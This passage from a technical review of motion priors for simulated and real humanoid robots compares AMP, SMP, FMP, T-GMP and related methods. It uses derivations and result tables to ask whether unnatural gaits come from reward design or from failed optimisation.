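Flailing would score 0.10 higher than the natural gait on the task reward alone, but adding the style reward puts the natural gait ahead by 0.35. Its style score of 0.9 means the movement is about twice as common in the recordings as in the policy's behavior so far. Once the policy adopts the gait, the style score should fall toward 0.75 and the total toward 0.80, still far above the total for flailing. Because the weights are equal, flailing gets the higher total only if it gains more in task reward than it loses in style reward.

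### The chi-squared claim

Peng and colleagues state that their loss minimizes the Pearson χ² divergence between recorded and policy transitions, a measure of difference that is zero when the two distributions are the same. They cite Mao and colleagues, whose theorem is narrower. Let a be the discriminator's label for generated examples, b its label for real ones, and c the score the generator aims for. Mao and colleagues showed that if b − a = 2 and b − c = 1, their objective is the χ² divergence between p_data + p_policy and 2p_policy. Their longer follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), gives the same conditions.

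AMP has a = −1 and b = 1, and its style reward is highest at D = 1, so c = 1. The first condition holds, but the second fails because b − c is 0 instead of 1. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover AMP. The theorem also concerns a different pair of quantities from the one Peng and colleagues name.

The failed condition matters less than it seems to. With the best discriminator, twice the objective of Mao and colleagues is

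∫ [(b − c)(p_data + p_policy) − (b − a)p_policy]² / (p_data + p_policy)

Since p_data and p_policy each add up to 1, multiplying out the square gives

2(b − c)² − 2(b − c)(b − a) + (b − a)² ∫ p_policy² / (p_data + p_policy)

The value c appears only in the first two terms, which do not depend on the policy, so changing c shifts the objective by a constant and leaves the best policy the same. Mao and colleagues also found that setting c equal to b worked about as well for images as meeting both conditions.

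Neither version describes AMP's training exactly. The formula includes an extra term for real examples and assumes that the discriminator is always the best possible. AMP updates its policy against a fixed, imperfect discriminator, and half of its reward comes from the task. The calculation in the previous table supports the weaker claim that a movement's style reward falls as the movement becomes more common in the policy than in the recordings.

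### Walking, jogging and running from one set of clips

The largest collection that Peng and colleagues used had 56 clips of eight people walking, jogging and running, 434 seconds in all. They used it to train a humanoid to move in a commanded direction at 1 to 5 meters per second. The humanoid walked at about 1 meter per second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran at about 4.5, though no label or planner specified which gait to use. It also leaned into turns and slowed down before sharp changes of direction.

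To test whether the recordings or the task caused the gait changes, the researchers trained other policies on only some of the recordings. The return ranges from 0 to 1 and measures only performance on the task.

| Recordings | Length | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 434 s | 0.90 |
| Running only | 204 s | 0.63 |
| Walking only | 230 s | 0.46 |

The policy trained on walking never ran, even when it missed the faster target speeds, and the one trained on running could not match the slower speeds. Switching between gaits therefore depended on having varied recordings. A single 18-second clip was enough to produce a zombie's shamble, with a return of 0.94 at a fixed speed of 1 meter per second.

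AMP can also combine movements that no clip shows together. From separate clips of walking and punching, a humanoid learned to walk up to a target and punch it. Doing two things at once was harder. From clips of walking and of waving, the humanoid learned to walk while holding its hand at a commanded height. Its return was 0.89 for each part of the task, but some of the movement looked unnatural when the hand had to be high.

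The researchers also tested AMP on copying single clips, with no task reward. The table gives the average distance between the body's joints and the recorded ones, relative to the pelvis, for some of the 20 motions:

| Motion | Tracking (m) | AMP (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Jog | 0.029 | 0.056 |
| Run | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| Cartwheel | 0.039 | 0.067 |
| Spin | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| Side flip | 0.191 | 0.124 |

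Tracking was more accurate than AMP on 18 of the 20 clips. Peng and colleagues describe the quality as comparable, which is fair for walking, where the gap is 1.2 centimeters, but overstates AMP's quality for running. They aligned the movements in time before measuring, but copying a clip is still the task best suited to tracking, because a tracking policy receives the clip's timing and AMP's policy does not.

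The gradient penalty contributed most to these results. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training and the final movements had visible flaws. Joint speeds also mattered for some clips. When the researchers removed them from the discriminator's features, a humanoid trained to copy a roll lay on the ground in a fixed pose.

Peng and colleagues compared AMP with a two-level system that used the same recordings. They first trained a low-level controller to track the recordings, then trained a second policy on the task alone to give that controller commands. This system learned new tasks faster, but its low-level controller first needed 300 million training steps. The second policy could also send commands unlike any used in the controller's training, which sometimes produced unnatural movement. AMP avoids some of this because its reward applies to the movement itself.

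### A prior that depends on the ground

A fixed style can conflict with the terrain. If the recordings show only people walking on flat ground, the style reward penalizes stretching out the arms to balance on a narrow beam. *T-GMP* addresses this by making the style depend on the shape of the ground.

The researchers recorded people on each type of terrain and retargeted the motion to Kuavo, a full-sized humanoid robot. The retargeted motion had errors such as floating feet, so they used it as a prior to train a separate simulated expert for each terrain. They recorded the experts' movements together with a height map of the nearby ground. From this data, they trained a generator that turns a height map and random numbers into a short sequence of plausible states.

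While the main policy trains, the generator supplies examples of good movement for the terrain the robot is on. The discriminator receives the terrain along with each transition. Its loss and the style reward have the same form as in AMP, but p_data and p_policy now refer to how common a movement is on that type of terrain, so stretched-out arms can earn a high style reward on a beam and a low one on a flat floor.

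The table shows the percentage of simulated attempts in which the robot crossed four of the seven terrains:

| Terrain | AMP | *T-GMP* | *T-GMP*, discriminator without terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 93.0 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| Narrow beam | 86.7 | 96.9 | 81.4 |
| Stairs, downward | 82.6 | 93.8 | 82.4 |
| Slope, downward | 96.1 | 100.0 | 97.7 |

The full method's movements were also the closest to the human recordings on every terrain, as measured by a statistical comparison of joint positions. Part of its success on stairs came from a separate penalty for poor footholds, but even without that penalty it outperformed AMP on all seven terrains. The evidence for the generator is weaker. Success on the beam fell to 78.5% when the researchers replaced the generated examples with ones drawn at random from the whole data set, but they did not report a test with recorded examples matched to the terrain,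 which might have worked as well as generated ones.

### Priors trained once

AMP trains a new discriminator for every policy, so each new task requires the recordings again. Peng and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a motion prior should be reusable, because its features contain no information about the task. Reusing the discriminator itself does not work. It has learned to tell the recordings apart from one policy's behavior, and its scores are unreliable when a new policy makes different mistakes.

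Mu, Zhang and colleagues, again including Peng, measured this failure in *SMP* (2025). They trained policies to reach a target in 12 styles of walking and used a separate classifier to check whether each policy moved in the intended style. An average of 96.2% of the movement matched the style with AMP's usual training, but only 20.5% did with a discriminator reused from an earlier policy for the same task. The old discriminator became less accurate as the new policy trained, which indicates that the policy was learning to exploit the discriminator's errors.

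Their alternative, the score-matching motion prior (SMP), uses a diffusion model trained only on recordings. The researchers add random noise to recorded windows of ten frames, and a network learns to predict the noise. It then stays fixed. During policy training, the program takes the body's last ten frames, adds noise ε, and compares it with the network's prediction ε̂:

r_style = exp(−w · average of ‖ε̂ − ε‖²)

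Here w sets how sharply the reward falls as the error grows. The error is small when the movement resembles the recordings, because the network can separate the noise from the movement. It grows when, for example, the elbows are in an odd position, because the network predicts part of that oddity as noise.

Heavy noise blurs the difference between strange and natural movement, so the network's predictions stay reliable even when the policy staggers early in training, but it hides details. Light noise preserves details but makes the error very sensitive to jitter. Mu and colleagues average the error over three fixed noise levels. Choosing a level at random, as is common for images, would make the reward fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the movement. The diffusion model also generates the starting poses, so policy training does not need the recordings.

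One such model, trained on 20 hours of walking in 100 styles, also scored 96.2% on the style test, although AMP had a separate discriminator for each style. On six single clips, both methods had an average position error of 0.046 meters. The researchers also created new styles by combining the model's arm predictions for one style with its leg predictions for another. A humanoid learned to run with its arms spread like an airplane's wings and its knees high, a combination that no recording showed.

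The fixed prior also allowed new movements. In a dodgeball task, the humanoid had less than half a second to avoid a ball, and its prior had been trained only on running. The humanoid still learned to jump and dodge, with a task return of 0.73, compared with 0.23 for AMP and 0.28 without a prior. The main drawback is computing time. In one comparison, training a policy took 11.5 hours with SMP and 6.2 with AMP, partly because the SMP model covered 100 styles and AMP's discriminator covered only one.

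AMP's reward for a movement depends on how often the policy already makes it, so recorded movements that the policy rarely makes get a higher reward. SMP's reward depends only on the movement itself, so a policy can repeat one natural movement forever without losing reward. This fixed reward makes training steadier but gives the policy no direct incentive to use the full variety of the recordings.

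### A corrected copy of the policy's own movement

*FMP* (Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) combines a reusable prior with a tracking-style reward. It uses a flow-matching model, which learns to turn noise into recorded motion in a few steps. At each moment of training, the program blends the robot's last 0.2 seconds of movement with noise, and the model turns the result back into a natural movement. The noise hides small faults but leaves the posture and direction visible, so the output is roughly a corrected version of what the robot just did. The reward measures how close the robot's movement was to the corrected version. It works like DeepMimic's reward, except that nobody has to select a clip or align it in time.

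The model can also take information about the task as input. For tennis, Cheng and colleagues trained it on 500 strokes reconstructed from video, each labeled with the point of contact, the ball's outgoing direction and the time left until contact. The correction then shows a stroke that suits the incoming ball. The task reward for hitting the ball applies only within about a tenth of a second of contact, so it gives almost no guidance on the approach and the backswing.

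The next table compares three priors trained on the same strokes. The distance measures how far the average and spread of the robot's movements are from those of the recordings, scaled so that 1 is the typical distance between two samples of the recordings.

| Prior | Balls struck, prior without task information | Balls struck, prior with task information | Distance from recordings, with task information |
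|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | 3% | 59% | 5.6 |
| SMP | 2% | 80% | 17.9 |
| FMP | 7% | 81% | 14.5 |

With the task reward alone, the policy struck 8% of balls, with a distance of 311. Giving the prior information about the ball therefore mattered far more than the choice of prior. A well-formed swing at the wrong time is natural but useless, and an ordinary motion prior rewards it as much as a well-timed one.

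AMP stayed closest to the recordings both in tennis and when a robot had to run to a goal. In the running task, its distance from the recordings was 1.9, compared with 5.4 for FMP and 5.8 for SMP. The discriminator from another task gave a distance of 316, worse than the 233 of a policy with no prior. At present, a reusable prior avoids retraining for each task, but the motion resembles the recordings somewhat less.

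FMP has a setting that controls how much of the robot's own movement remains after noise is added. When much of it remains, the correction preserves the stroke the robot is already playing, forehand or backhand, even if the command was for the other. In the tests, most policies played mainly forehands at the highest setting but used the two strokes much more evenly at the lowest.

Because the correction is an explicit movement, the designer can apply the reward to only part of the body. In a test with 14 styles of walking, Cheng and colleagues rewarded the legs and feet, but not the arms and torso, for resembling the recordings. The legs stayed close to the recordings, at a distance of 9.0. The upper body's distance was 735, compared with 16.7 when the reward covered the whole body. The robot reached every goal in both cases, so the task did not require natural arm movement.

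## Are strange gaits what the reward asks for, or failures of search?

The best remedy for a strange gait depends on what caused it. If the gait earns the highest return available, better training will not remove it, so the designer has to change the reward or the body. If training got stuck at a local optimum, a better algorithm or a better way of commanding the body might be enough, and the designer could keep a simple reward.

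One test is to give the same body a natural gait and score it with the task reward alone. If the natural gait scores higher than the strange one, the search failed, because training missed a better solution. If it scores lower, that is weaker evidence that the reward favors the strange gait, since a gait copied from a person may not be the best natural gait for that body.

Earlier experiments have produced strange gaits for both reasons. Lee and colleagues tested two controllers with the same body and reward. One produced an even sprint at 4.7 meters per second, and the other produced a lopsided gait, more like an awkward fast walk, at 2.6 meters per second, so the lopsided gait was a failure of search. In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers*, the humanoid that rolled up the stairs scored higher than the one that walked, so the reward favored rolling.

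### Throwing and kicking

The DeepMimic experiments suggest that both causes can occur with the same body and algorithm. Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid to hit a target with a ball and, separately, with its foot. For each task, they compared policies trained on the task reward, on imitation of a recorded pitch or spinning kick, and on both. The table shows how often each policy hit the target in 100 trials:

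| Task | Task reward only | Imitation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing | 93% | 5% | 75% |
| Kicking | 55% | 19% | 99% |

In the throwing task, the target was 2.5 to 3.5 meters away. The task reward at each step was exp(−4d²), where d is the distance in meters between ball and target, and it rose to 1 once the ball had hit. Before a hit, the reward was practically zero at 3 meters, 0.02 at 1 meter and 0.37 at half a meter. It had no term for throwing, and the policy trained on it alone ran to the target with the ball. That policy hit the target more often than the one that also had to imitate a pitch.

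In the kicking task, the policy that imitated the spinning kick hit the target almost every time. A policy trained with only the same task reward hit it about half the time. Training on the task alone therefore failed to find a much better solution that existed.

Together, the results show that imitation can restrict a policy when an easier, unintended solution, such as carrying the ball, works well, or guide it when success requires a movement that trial and error rarely finds, such as a spinning kick.

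The evidence for throwing is weaker because it is a success rate rather than a return. The reward is 1 for every step after a hit, so an early hit earns more than a late one, and an accurate pitch might earn more than running to the target. Most of Peng and colleagues' results also come from a single training run per policy, although they observed consistent behavior when they repeated runs.

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar split over many more tasks. It compares policies trained on one task each with a general controller that learned from human motion, without training on the tasks. Human raters watched videos of 45 tasks defined by a reward and 50 defined by a goal to reach, and judged the general controller more human-like in the large majority of cases. The general controller also succeeded more often on the goal tasks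 but scored lower on the reward tasks, possibly because it moved more like a human. These lower scores do not show that human-like movement must earn less reward, because the controller had not trained on those rewards.

### Why motors run at their limits

There is a mathematical reason to blame the reward for jitter. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) examines why trained policies so often run motors at full power in one direction and then the other, a pattern engineers call bang-bang control.

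Consider one motor with a command a between −1 and 1. The body's state s changes according to

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a

where f describes how the body moves without the motor and g describes the motor's effect. The policy should maximize the total of r(s) − c(a) over time, where r is the reward for the state and c is the cost of the command. According to Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in control theory, the best command at each moment maximizes

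σa − c(a)

The number σ measures how much future reward the body gains from a slightly larger command. With no action cost, only σa remains, which is a straight line in a. Unless σ is exactly zero, the best command is therefore at one end of the range, full power forward if σ is positive and full power backward if σ is negative.

With a squared cost, c(a) = ka², the expression is a curve with its peak where σ − 2ka = 0, or

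a = σ/(2k), limited to between −1 and 1

If σ is 0.5, the best command is 0.25 when the cost weight k is 1, and 0.5 when k is 0.5. When k is 0.25 or less, the best command is full power. A progress-only reward has a small k, so it leads to full power in many situations. The shape of the cost also matters. If the cost is instead the absolute size of the command, the best command is either zero or full power.

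A joint jitters when σ keeps changing sign. Each change flips the motor from one limit to the other, so the joint's acceleration changes abruptly. The sign can change often when a joint only needs to stay near one position, because small errors in opposite directions need opposite corrections.

The derivation assumes smooth, predictable physics, but a walking body hits the ground at every step. Seyde and colleagues therefore tested the idea by training policies that could choose only full power forward or backward. These policies generally performed about as well as ordinary ones, which could choose any command, on standard simulated tasks across four algorithms. The ordinary policies also often learned to use nearly full power in either direction, especially on a two-legged walker and a quadruped.

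Extreme commands also make exploration easier, which could explain their success. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained new policies to copy ordinary policies that had already been trained. The copies restricted to full power did well on every task except the humanoid one, which included an action cost. On that task, the use of extreme commands varied between motors and between seeds. The evidence that the reward favors extreme commands is therefore stronger for simpler bodies than for humanoids.

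Penalties on large or abrupt commands made the quadruped's control smoother but could lower its return under the original reward, as we would expect if that reward favored jitter. But Ahn and colleagues found that their smoothness penalty raised the average return in all ten combinations of task and algorithm they tested. A penalty cannot raise the highest possible return, so in those cases it must have helped the search. Trembling can be optimal under a reward without action costs, but it can also be a training error.

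### Hopping on one leg

Strange gaits also appear without a neural network. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) trained policies that compute each motor command as a weighted sum of measurements of the body's state. The algorithm tries small random changes to all the weights, along with the opposite of each change, and moves the weights toward the changes that produced more reward.

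On the standard humanoid, the best policy had an average return of 11,600, higher than any the researchers had found in earlier work. The humanoid receives 5 points for every step it stays up, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000. The researchers' threshold for success was 6,000, which requires only about one point per step beyond the 5 for staying up. The best policy earned 6.6 beyond those 5.

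Mania and colleagues then repeated the training with 100 random seeds. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backward or moved in a swirl. These gaits appeared on seeds where training was slow, and the researchers described them as local optima. The return of 11,600 came from the best run, not from the hopping gait. It shows that the simple policy could earn much more reward than standing still, but not that the resulting gait looked natural.

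The bonus for staying up created another local optimum. Learning to walk requires risking early falls, which the bonus discouraged, so the algorithm often found policies that stood still. The researchers removed the bonus during training and restored it for evaluation. Like the fading assistance that Yu and colleagues used, this changed the training but not how the final policy was judged.

Heess and colleagues found that different gaits sometimes earn the same return, so variation in gait between seeds does not prove that the search failed.

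### Changing the algorithm

*FastTD3* (2025) reports a case where changing the algorithm made a robot's movement less natural. If strange gaits came only from poor search, a better algorithm should have the opposite effect. A reward that produced a natural walk on the Unitree G1 with PPO led to arm movements too abrupt for the real robot when used with the FastTD3 algorithm. Stronger penalties made the FastTD3 gait smoother, but with those penalties PPO learned slowly and produced a walk that was too slow.

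The paper suggests that designers tuned the existing reward for PPO. A reward can therefore seem complete because people adjusted it until one algorithm's results looked right. Comparing the two algorithms' returns would be more informative than comparing their gaits. If the abrupt arm movements earned more, PPO happened to walk naturally because it failed to maximize the reward. If they earned less, FastTD3 missed a better solution.

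A variant of the same algorithm worked well for sprinting. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (Wang, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of a competitive sprinter with 136 muscles, including some at the shoulders and elbows. The reward was forward speed, plus a bonus for meeting the task's rules, minus a penalty for pushing joints past their limits. It had no terms for effort or symmetry.

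A simulator generated experience at 1,000 times real time, and each policy trained in a few hours on one graphics card. The model ran a full 100 meters, landing on its toes and lifting its thighs high, and the researchers describe the movement as nearly realistic. This fits the failed-search explanation, because a simple reward was enough when training had very large amounts of simulated experience. But the researchers also matched the body to a competitive sprinter's size and strength, so it is unclear how much of the natural movement came from better search.

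The same project also had to correct errors in the body model. A contact point under the heel gave unrealistic leverage and grip, which policies exploited by landing on the heel. Better search would only have found policies that exploited the error more fully. The researchers raised the contact point and reduced its friction, which discouraged heel landings.

The difference between the tasks may explain why similar algorithms gave good results for the sprinter but not for the G1. Wasted movement slows a sprinter, but it doesn't necessarily stop a robot from walking.

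### Starting from a natural gait

Studies that begin with natural movement and then train on a task come closest to the test. Vainshtein, Rimon and colleagues (2025), in *Task Tokens*, started from MaskedMimic, a controller trained on a large collection of human motion capture. In one version, they adjusted the whole network using only the task reward. In another, they froze MaskedMimic and trained a small second network to give it instructions. They also trained policies from scratch with PPO. The table shows average success rates over five runs:

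| Task | From scratch | Whole network adjusted | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point with one hand | 89.9% | 93.7% | 94.9% |
| Walk in a given direction | 97.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Walk one way while facing another | 32.6% | 87.4% | 88.7% |
| Long jump | 61.9% | 47.4% | 99.8% |
| Walk to a target and strike it | 81.4% | 83.1% | 76.6% |

For the first three tasks, the frozen network also received hand-specified targets for some joints.

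The natural start clearly helped in the third task, where many runs from scratch missed solutions that the pretrained controller could reach. But Vainshtein and colleagues report that the fully adjusted controller lacked the human-like quality of the frozen one, although the two controllers had similar success rates on the first three tasks. They also describe a common error in reward-based training for the striking task, in which the character walks to the target backward. A reward for getting closer allows this because it does not specify which way to face.

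The loss of a natural gait has at least three possible explanations. A stranger gait may earn more reward on the task. Both gaits may earn the same reward, so that random changes gradually erase the natural one. Or the natural gait may earn more, but training updates damage it because the program's estimates of future reward are unreliable at the start of a new task. Researchers call the loss of earlier learning during new training catastrophic forgetting.

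Robotics researchers often try to prevent this loss. In *PreCi*, Jung, Gu and colleagues (2025) first trained the humanoid robot Digit to imitate a conventional controller based on a simplified physics model. They then used reinforcement learning to make the robot faster and steadier on difficult ground. During this stage, an extra term kept the policy's actions close to the original controller's, but only when the simplified model was valid.

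*Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a dissertation that includes this work, says the problem is that fine-tuning degrades the natural gait learned earlier. With the safeguard, Digit reached 1.5 meters per second and crossed a whiteboard covered with poppy seeds or olive oil. Its original gait came from an engineered controller, so the result does not directly show what happens to a gait learned from people.

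In *GaitSpan*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) froze a walking policy, ran it at several rhythms and trained a second network to combine and correct the results for jogging and running. They warn that further training can overwrite earlier skills unless something protects them. Such safeguards suggest that researchers do not trust a new reward to preserve a good gait, but they also hide what gait the reward alone would have produced.

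### An experiment that could settle the matter

A decisive experiment would use one body and one progress-only reward:

1. Train a policy with the task reward and a motion prior. Then maximize its task return while keeping its movement within a fixed distance of the recordings, to find the best natural gait for that body.
2. Keep the policy fixed while the program learns to estimate future task reward, so that poor estimates do not damage the gait.
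3. Remove the motion prior and continue training with small updates, using many seeds and several algorithms. Continue some runs with the prior in place to check that the procedure itself does not spoil the gait.
4. Train other policies from scratch on the task reward for the same total number of steps.

The comparison would use only the task return, with the style reward left out. The main possibilities are:

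| Natural gait's return compared with the strange gait's | After removal of the prior | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | The gait stays natural | Failed search |
| About equal | The gait drifts in different directions across runs | Indifferent reward |
| Lower | The gait becomes strange as its return rises | Reward that favors strangeness |

If the natural gait earns more but still disappears, the training updates are probably at fault.

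The experiment should measure arm movement, left-right differences and jitter separately, because their causes may differ. For example, when the prior is removed, a humanoid might keep its even stride but start to jitter as its return rises. In that case, better search could fix a limp, but stopping the jitter would require a different reward or body.

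## What a motion prior costs and how it fails

A motion prior adds a second training objective, so the policy must resemble the recorded motion as well as do the task. Supporters say this improves the style of movement with little loss in task performance. Critics say it limits the policy to the movements in the recordings, and that training can maximize a style reward, like any reward, in unintended ways.

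### When a prior costs little

Peng and colleagues compared AMP with policies trained on the task reward alone. AMP reached comparable task returns with much more lifelike movement. They reported the comparison as learning curves, so small differences are hard to judge.

Cheng and colleagues found similar results. When a humanoid had to run to a goal or follow steering commands, policies with and without a prior completed the task about equally well. In a box-carrying task, a prior helped. With the task reward alone, the robot set the box down at the goal in 43% of attempts, though the three training runs varied widely. An ordinary prior raised this to 55%, and a prior that also received the positions of the box and the goal raised it to 83%.

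When the task reward doesn't determine the gait, we would expect a motion prior to reduce task performance very little, because many gaits do the task equally well and the prior can favor a natural one.

A motion prior hurts task performance when the recordings contain no good way to do the task. In AMP's heading task, the return fell from 0.90 with mixed clips to 0.46 with walking alone and 0.63 with running alone. At a target speed of 5 meters per second, the policy trained only on walking could either walk and miss the target or run and lose style reward, because its clips included no running. The running policy had the opposite problem at 1 meter per second.

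The style of the recordings can also hinder a task, even when they cover the right kind of movement. A humanoid dribbling a soccer ball had a return of 0.78 with ordinary walking and running clips, but 0.60 with a clip of a zombie-like shamble.

### The exchange rate between style and task

The weights on the task and style rewards determine how much task performance a policy will give up for style. A perfect AMP discriminator would give an average style reward of 0.75 to a policy that reproduces the recordings exactly, and 0 to movement that isn't in them. Suppose the task reward also runs from 0 to 1, and a policy that follows the recordings can get a task reward of t. With both weights at 0.5, following the recordings gives a total reward of 0.5t + 0.375 per step, while abandoning them and doing the task perfectly gives 0.5. The policy therefore gets more reward by abandoning the recordings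 only if t is below 0.25.

The same calculation for other weights gives very different thresholds:

| Style weight | Task weight | Leaving the recordings pays if t is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92 |

A real discriminator penalizes small departures less harshly, so these thresholds are only a rough guide. Still, they show how much depends on the weights, which researchers usually choose by hand. Peng and colleagues weighted the style and task rewards equally in every task. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) gave style a weight of 0.1 and the task 0.9 in the AMP controllers it used for comparison.

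In *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of setting the style weight too high or too low. They trained a simulated GR1 humanoid to walk on flat ground, stairs and stepping stones, using human motion recorded only on flat ground. With half of the total weight on style, the policy imitated the recordings closely but failed on the stairs and stepping stones. With no weight on style, it could do the tasks but moved less like the recordings.

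Their remedy adjusts the weight during training. The program first trains the policy on the task alone to find out how well it can do. It then maximizes style while keeping the task return above a chosen fraction α of the best value so far. The program shifts weight to the task when the return falls below that limit and back to style when the return is above it. Huang and colleagues used a similar mechanism to limit a robot's energy use.

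With this approach, policies earned task rewards close to those of policies trained on the task alone. This held on all six tasks, including those with a robot arm and a four-legged robot. The policies also imitated the recordings better than any fixed-weight policy that could do the task.

Someone still has to choose α, but its meaning is clearer than that of a weight. When the robot arm had to reach a target and the demonstration followed a wavy path, α = 1 made the arm ignore the demonstration. At 0.9 it adopted part of the wave, and at 0.8 it followed the wave fully. The method controls how much the policy imitates, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate useful features of a demonstration from harmful ones.

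Cheng and colleagues avoid adding the two rewards in some of their tasks and multiply them instead:

r = r_task × (β + (1 − β) r_style)

The reward also includes a factor for smooth actions, omitted here. A policy that ignores the task gets no reward, however natural its movement. If a policy does the task but has a style reward of zero, it still gets a fraction β of the task reward, so an untrained policy has a reward to learn from.

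### Turning the prior off for running and jumping

A simpler remedy is to use the prior only for some gaits. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-legged robot with 12 motors and no upper body in five gaits. They used AMP for walking, goose-stepping and stair climbing, which repeat regularly and depend on stability. They left it out for running and jumping, arguing that these need larger and faster movements than the recordings contained.

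Each gait had its own policy, and all five policies worked on the real robot. The table shows the researchers' estimated success rates. It also shows the most that the style reward could add per step, calculated from the published weights:

| Gait | Motion prior | Largest style contribution | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Yes | 0.06 | 95% |
| Goose-stepping | Yes | 0.18 | 97% |
| Stair climbing | Yes | 0.06 | 85% |
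| Running | No | 0 | 96% |
| Jumping | No | 0 | 83% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that motion priors help with regular gaits and hinder highly dynamic ones. They state in the abstract that selective use outperformed uniform use on all five gaits, but they report no comparison of the two. The training curves compare goose-stepping with AMP to jumping without it, so the gait and the prior change together. For running, they say only that a strong prior "would likely" lead to something closer to a fast walk. The robot ran without a prior at a 96% success rate, but this doesn't show that a prior would have made it run worse.

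The prior was also a small part of the reward. For walking, it could add at most 0.06 per step, while the term for matching the commanded speed had a weight of 5 before the task reward was scaled by 0.8. All five policies also earned reward for following hand-designed joint movements. Much of the walking gait's regularity may therefore have come from those movements.

Other work suggests that speed alone does not make a prior unsuitable. AMP's humanoid ran at about 4.5 meters per second when its recordings included running. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) also keeps a prior for running, but uses separate discriminators for walking, running and getting up. During training, a simple rule selects one based on the robot's posture and command. A single policy learns all three movements and does not need the rule after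 training. If suitable recordings of fast movement exist, using them seems a better first step than dropping the prior.

### Natural scores for unnatural movement

The style reward can fail even without a competing task. Peng and colleagues trained humanoids to copy single motion clips, and when the discriminator's input left out velocities, a humanoid that was supposed to roll held a fixed pose on the ground.

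The discriminator still received two successive poses, which were in principle enough to calculate the speed. But the poses were only a thirtieth of a second apart. A body that takes two seconds to roll over turns 6 degrees in that time, so a motionless body can look much like a rolling one. Adding velocities made the difference explicit and largely solved the problem.

A front flip failed for another reason. The humanoid shuffled forward and stayed on its feet, even though the discriminator received velocities. Its average position error was 0.425 meters, compared with 0.278 meters for tracking, which also had difficulty with this clip. The shuffle resembles the backward hop in DeepMimic, which earned most of the reward for a backflip even though the character never flipped.

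AMP scores each short transition separately, so the character can probably earn some style reward by imitating the upright parts of the clip and skipping the rotation, while a poor attempt at a flip ends in a fall. Peng and colleagues describe the shuffle as a local optimum: a proper flip would earn more, but training did not find it. Tracking can discourage such solutions by ending an episode when the body strays too far from the pose set for that moment. AMP cannot do this because it does not set a pose for each moment.

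A discriminator that receives longer stretches of movement has more information about whether a flip or roll is under way. *ADP* (2026) replaces single transitions with windows of motion dynamics and keeps AMP's squared loss and a gradient penalty. A longer window should make a held pose easier to detect, but it alone cannot help a policy that never attempts the flip.

The clearest cases of gaming come from discriminators that are no longer trained. Ordinary AMP updates the discriminator as the policy changes, so a trick that earns undeserved reward tends to stop working, whereas a frozen discriminator keeps rewarding it. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, a policy trained with a reused discriminator moved less like the recordings than one trained with no prior. Their own frozen prior kept the movement close to the recordings, so a fixed score is not always so easy to exploit.

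### Copying only some of the recordings

A policy trained with AMP on a large, varied collection of recordings may copy a few movements and ignore the rest. Researchers call this mode collapse, a term from image generation, where a network may produce only a few kinds of picture. Peng and colleagues list it among AMP's limitations and warn that the ignored movements may be better for the task.

In theory, AMP discourages this. Suppose a policy reproduces only a fraction f of the recorded movement, with everything in that part in the right proportions. The perfect discriminator's style reward is then

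1 − 1/(1 + f)²

With an ideal discriminator, the reward is 0.75 for a policy that reproduces all the reference movements, 0.56 for one that reproduces half, and 0.36 for one that reproduces a quarter. The policy would receive close to 1 for trying a missing movement, but small random changes to a walk rarely turn it into a roll. A real discriminator may also lower the reward for the repeated movements less than it should.

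Mode collapse can also happen within a single stride. When the recordings fit the task poorly, the discriminator can easily tell them from the policy's movement, so its score gives the policy little guidance. Wen and colleagues found that their humanoid then repeated only part of the walking cycle. To counter this, they added mirror images of all movements to the discriminator's training data and averaged the style reward over each movement and its mirror image.

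The robot's symmetry score measures how closely its movement matches its mirror image, with 1 being perfect. The score rose from 0.78 to 0.81 on flat ground, from 0.74 to 0.81 on stairs, and from 0.64 to 0.72 on stepping stones. These gains are modest, and they address only the kind of collapse that makes a gait lopsided.

Another remedy is to give the discriminator the intended movement as an input. *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025) uses a label for walking, running or jumping, so a good walk no longer earns full style reward when the command is to jump. *T-GMP* uses the shape of the ground in the same way, to keep the styles for different terrains from merging.

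Labeling recordings takes work, and it may not be obvious which ones suit which situation. In *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) have the program learn this during training. In each situation, it gives more weight to recordings similar to the movements that turned out better than expected. For example, it came to favor fast running for a distant target straight ahead and walking for a near one.

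They tested the method on five tasks with the same collection of walking and running clips. The table shows the average task return:

| Task | AMP | AMP with learned relevance | SMP | SMP with learned relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 408 | 467 | 376 | 437 |
| Steering | 299 | 480 | 496 | 512 |
| Follow a path | 184 | 302 | 252 | 268 |
| Dodgeball | 424 | 458 | 447 | 471 |
| Dribbling | 319 | 456 | 458 | 466 |

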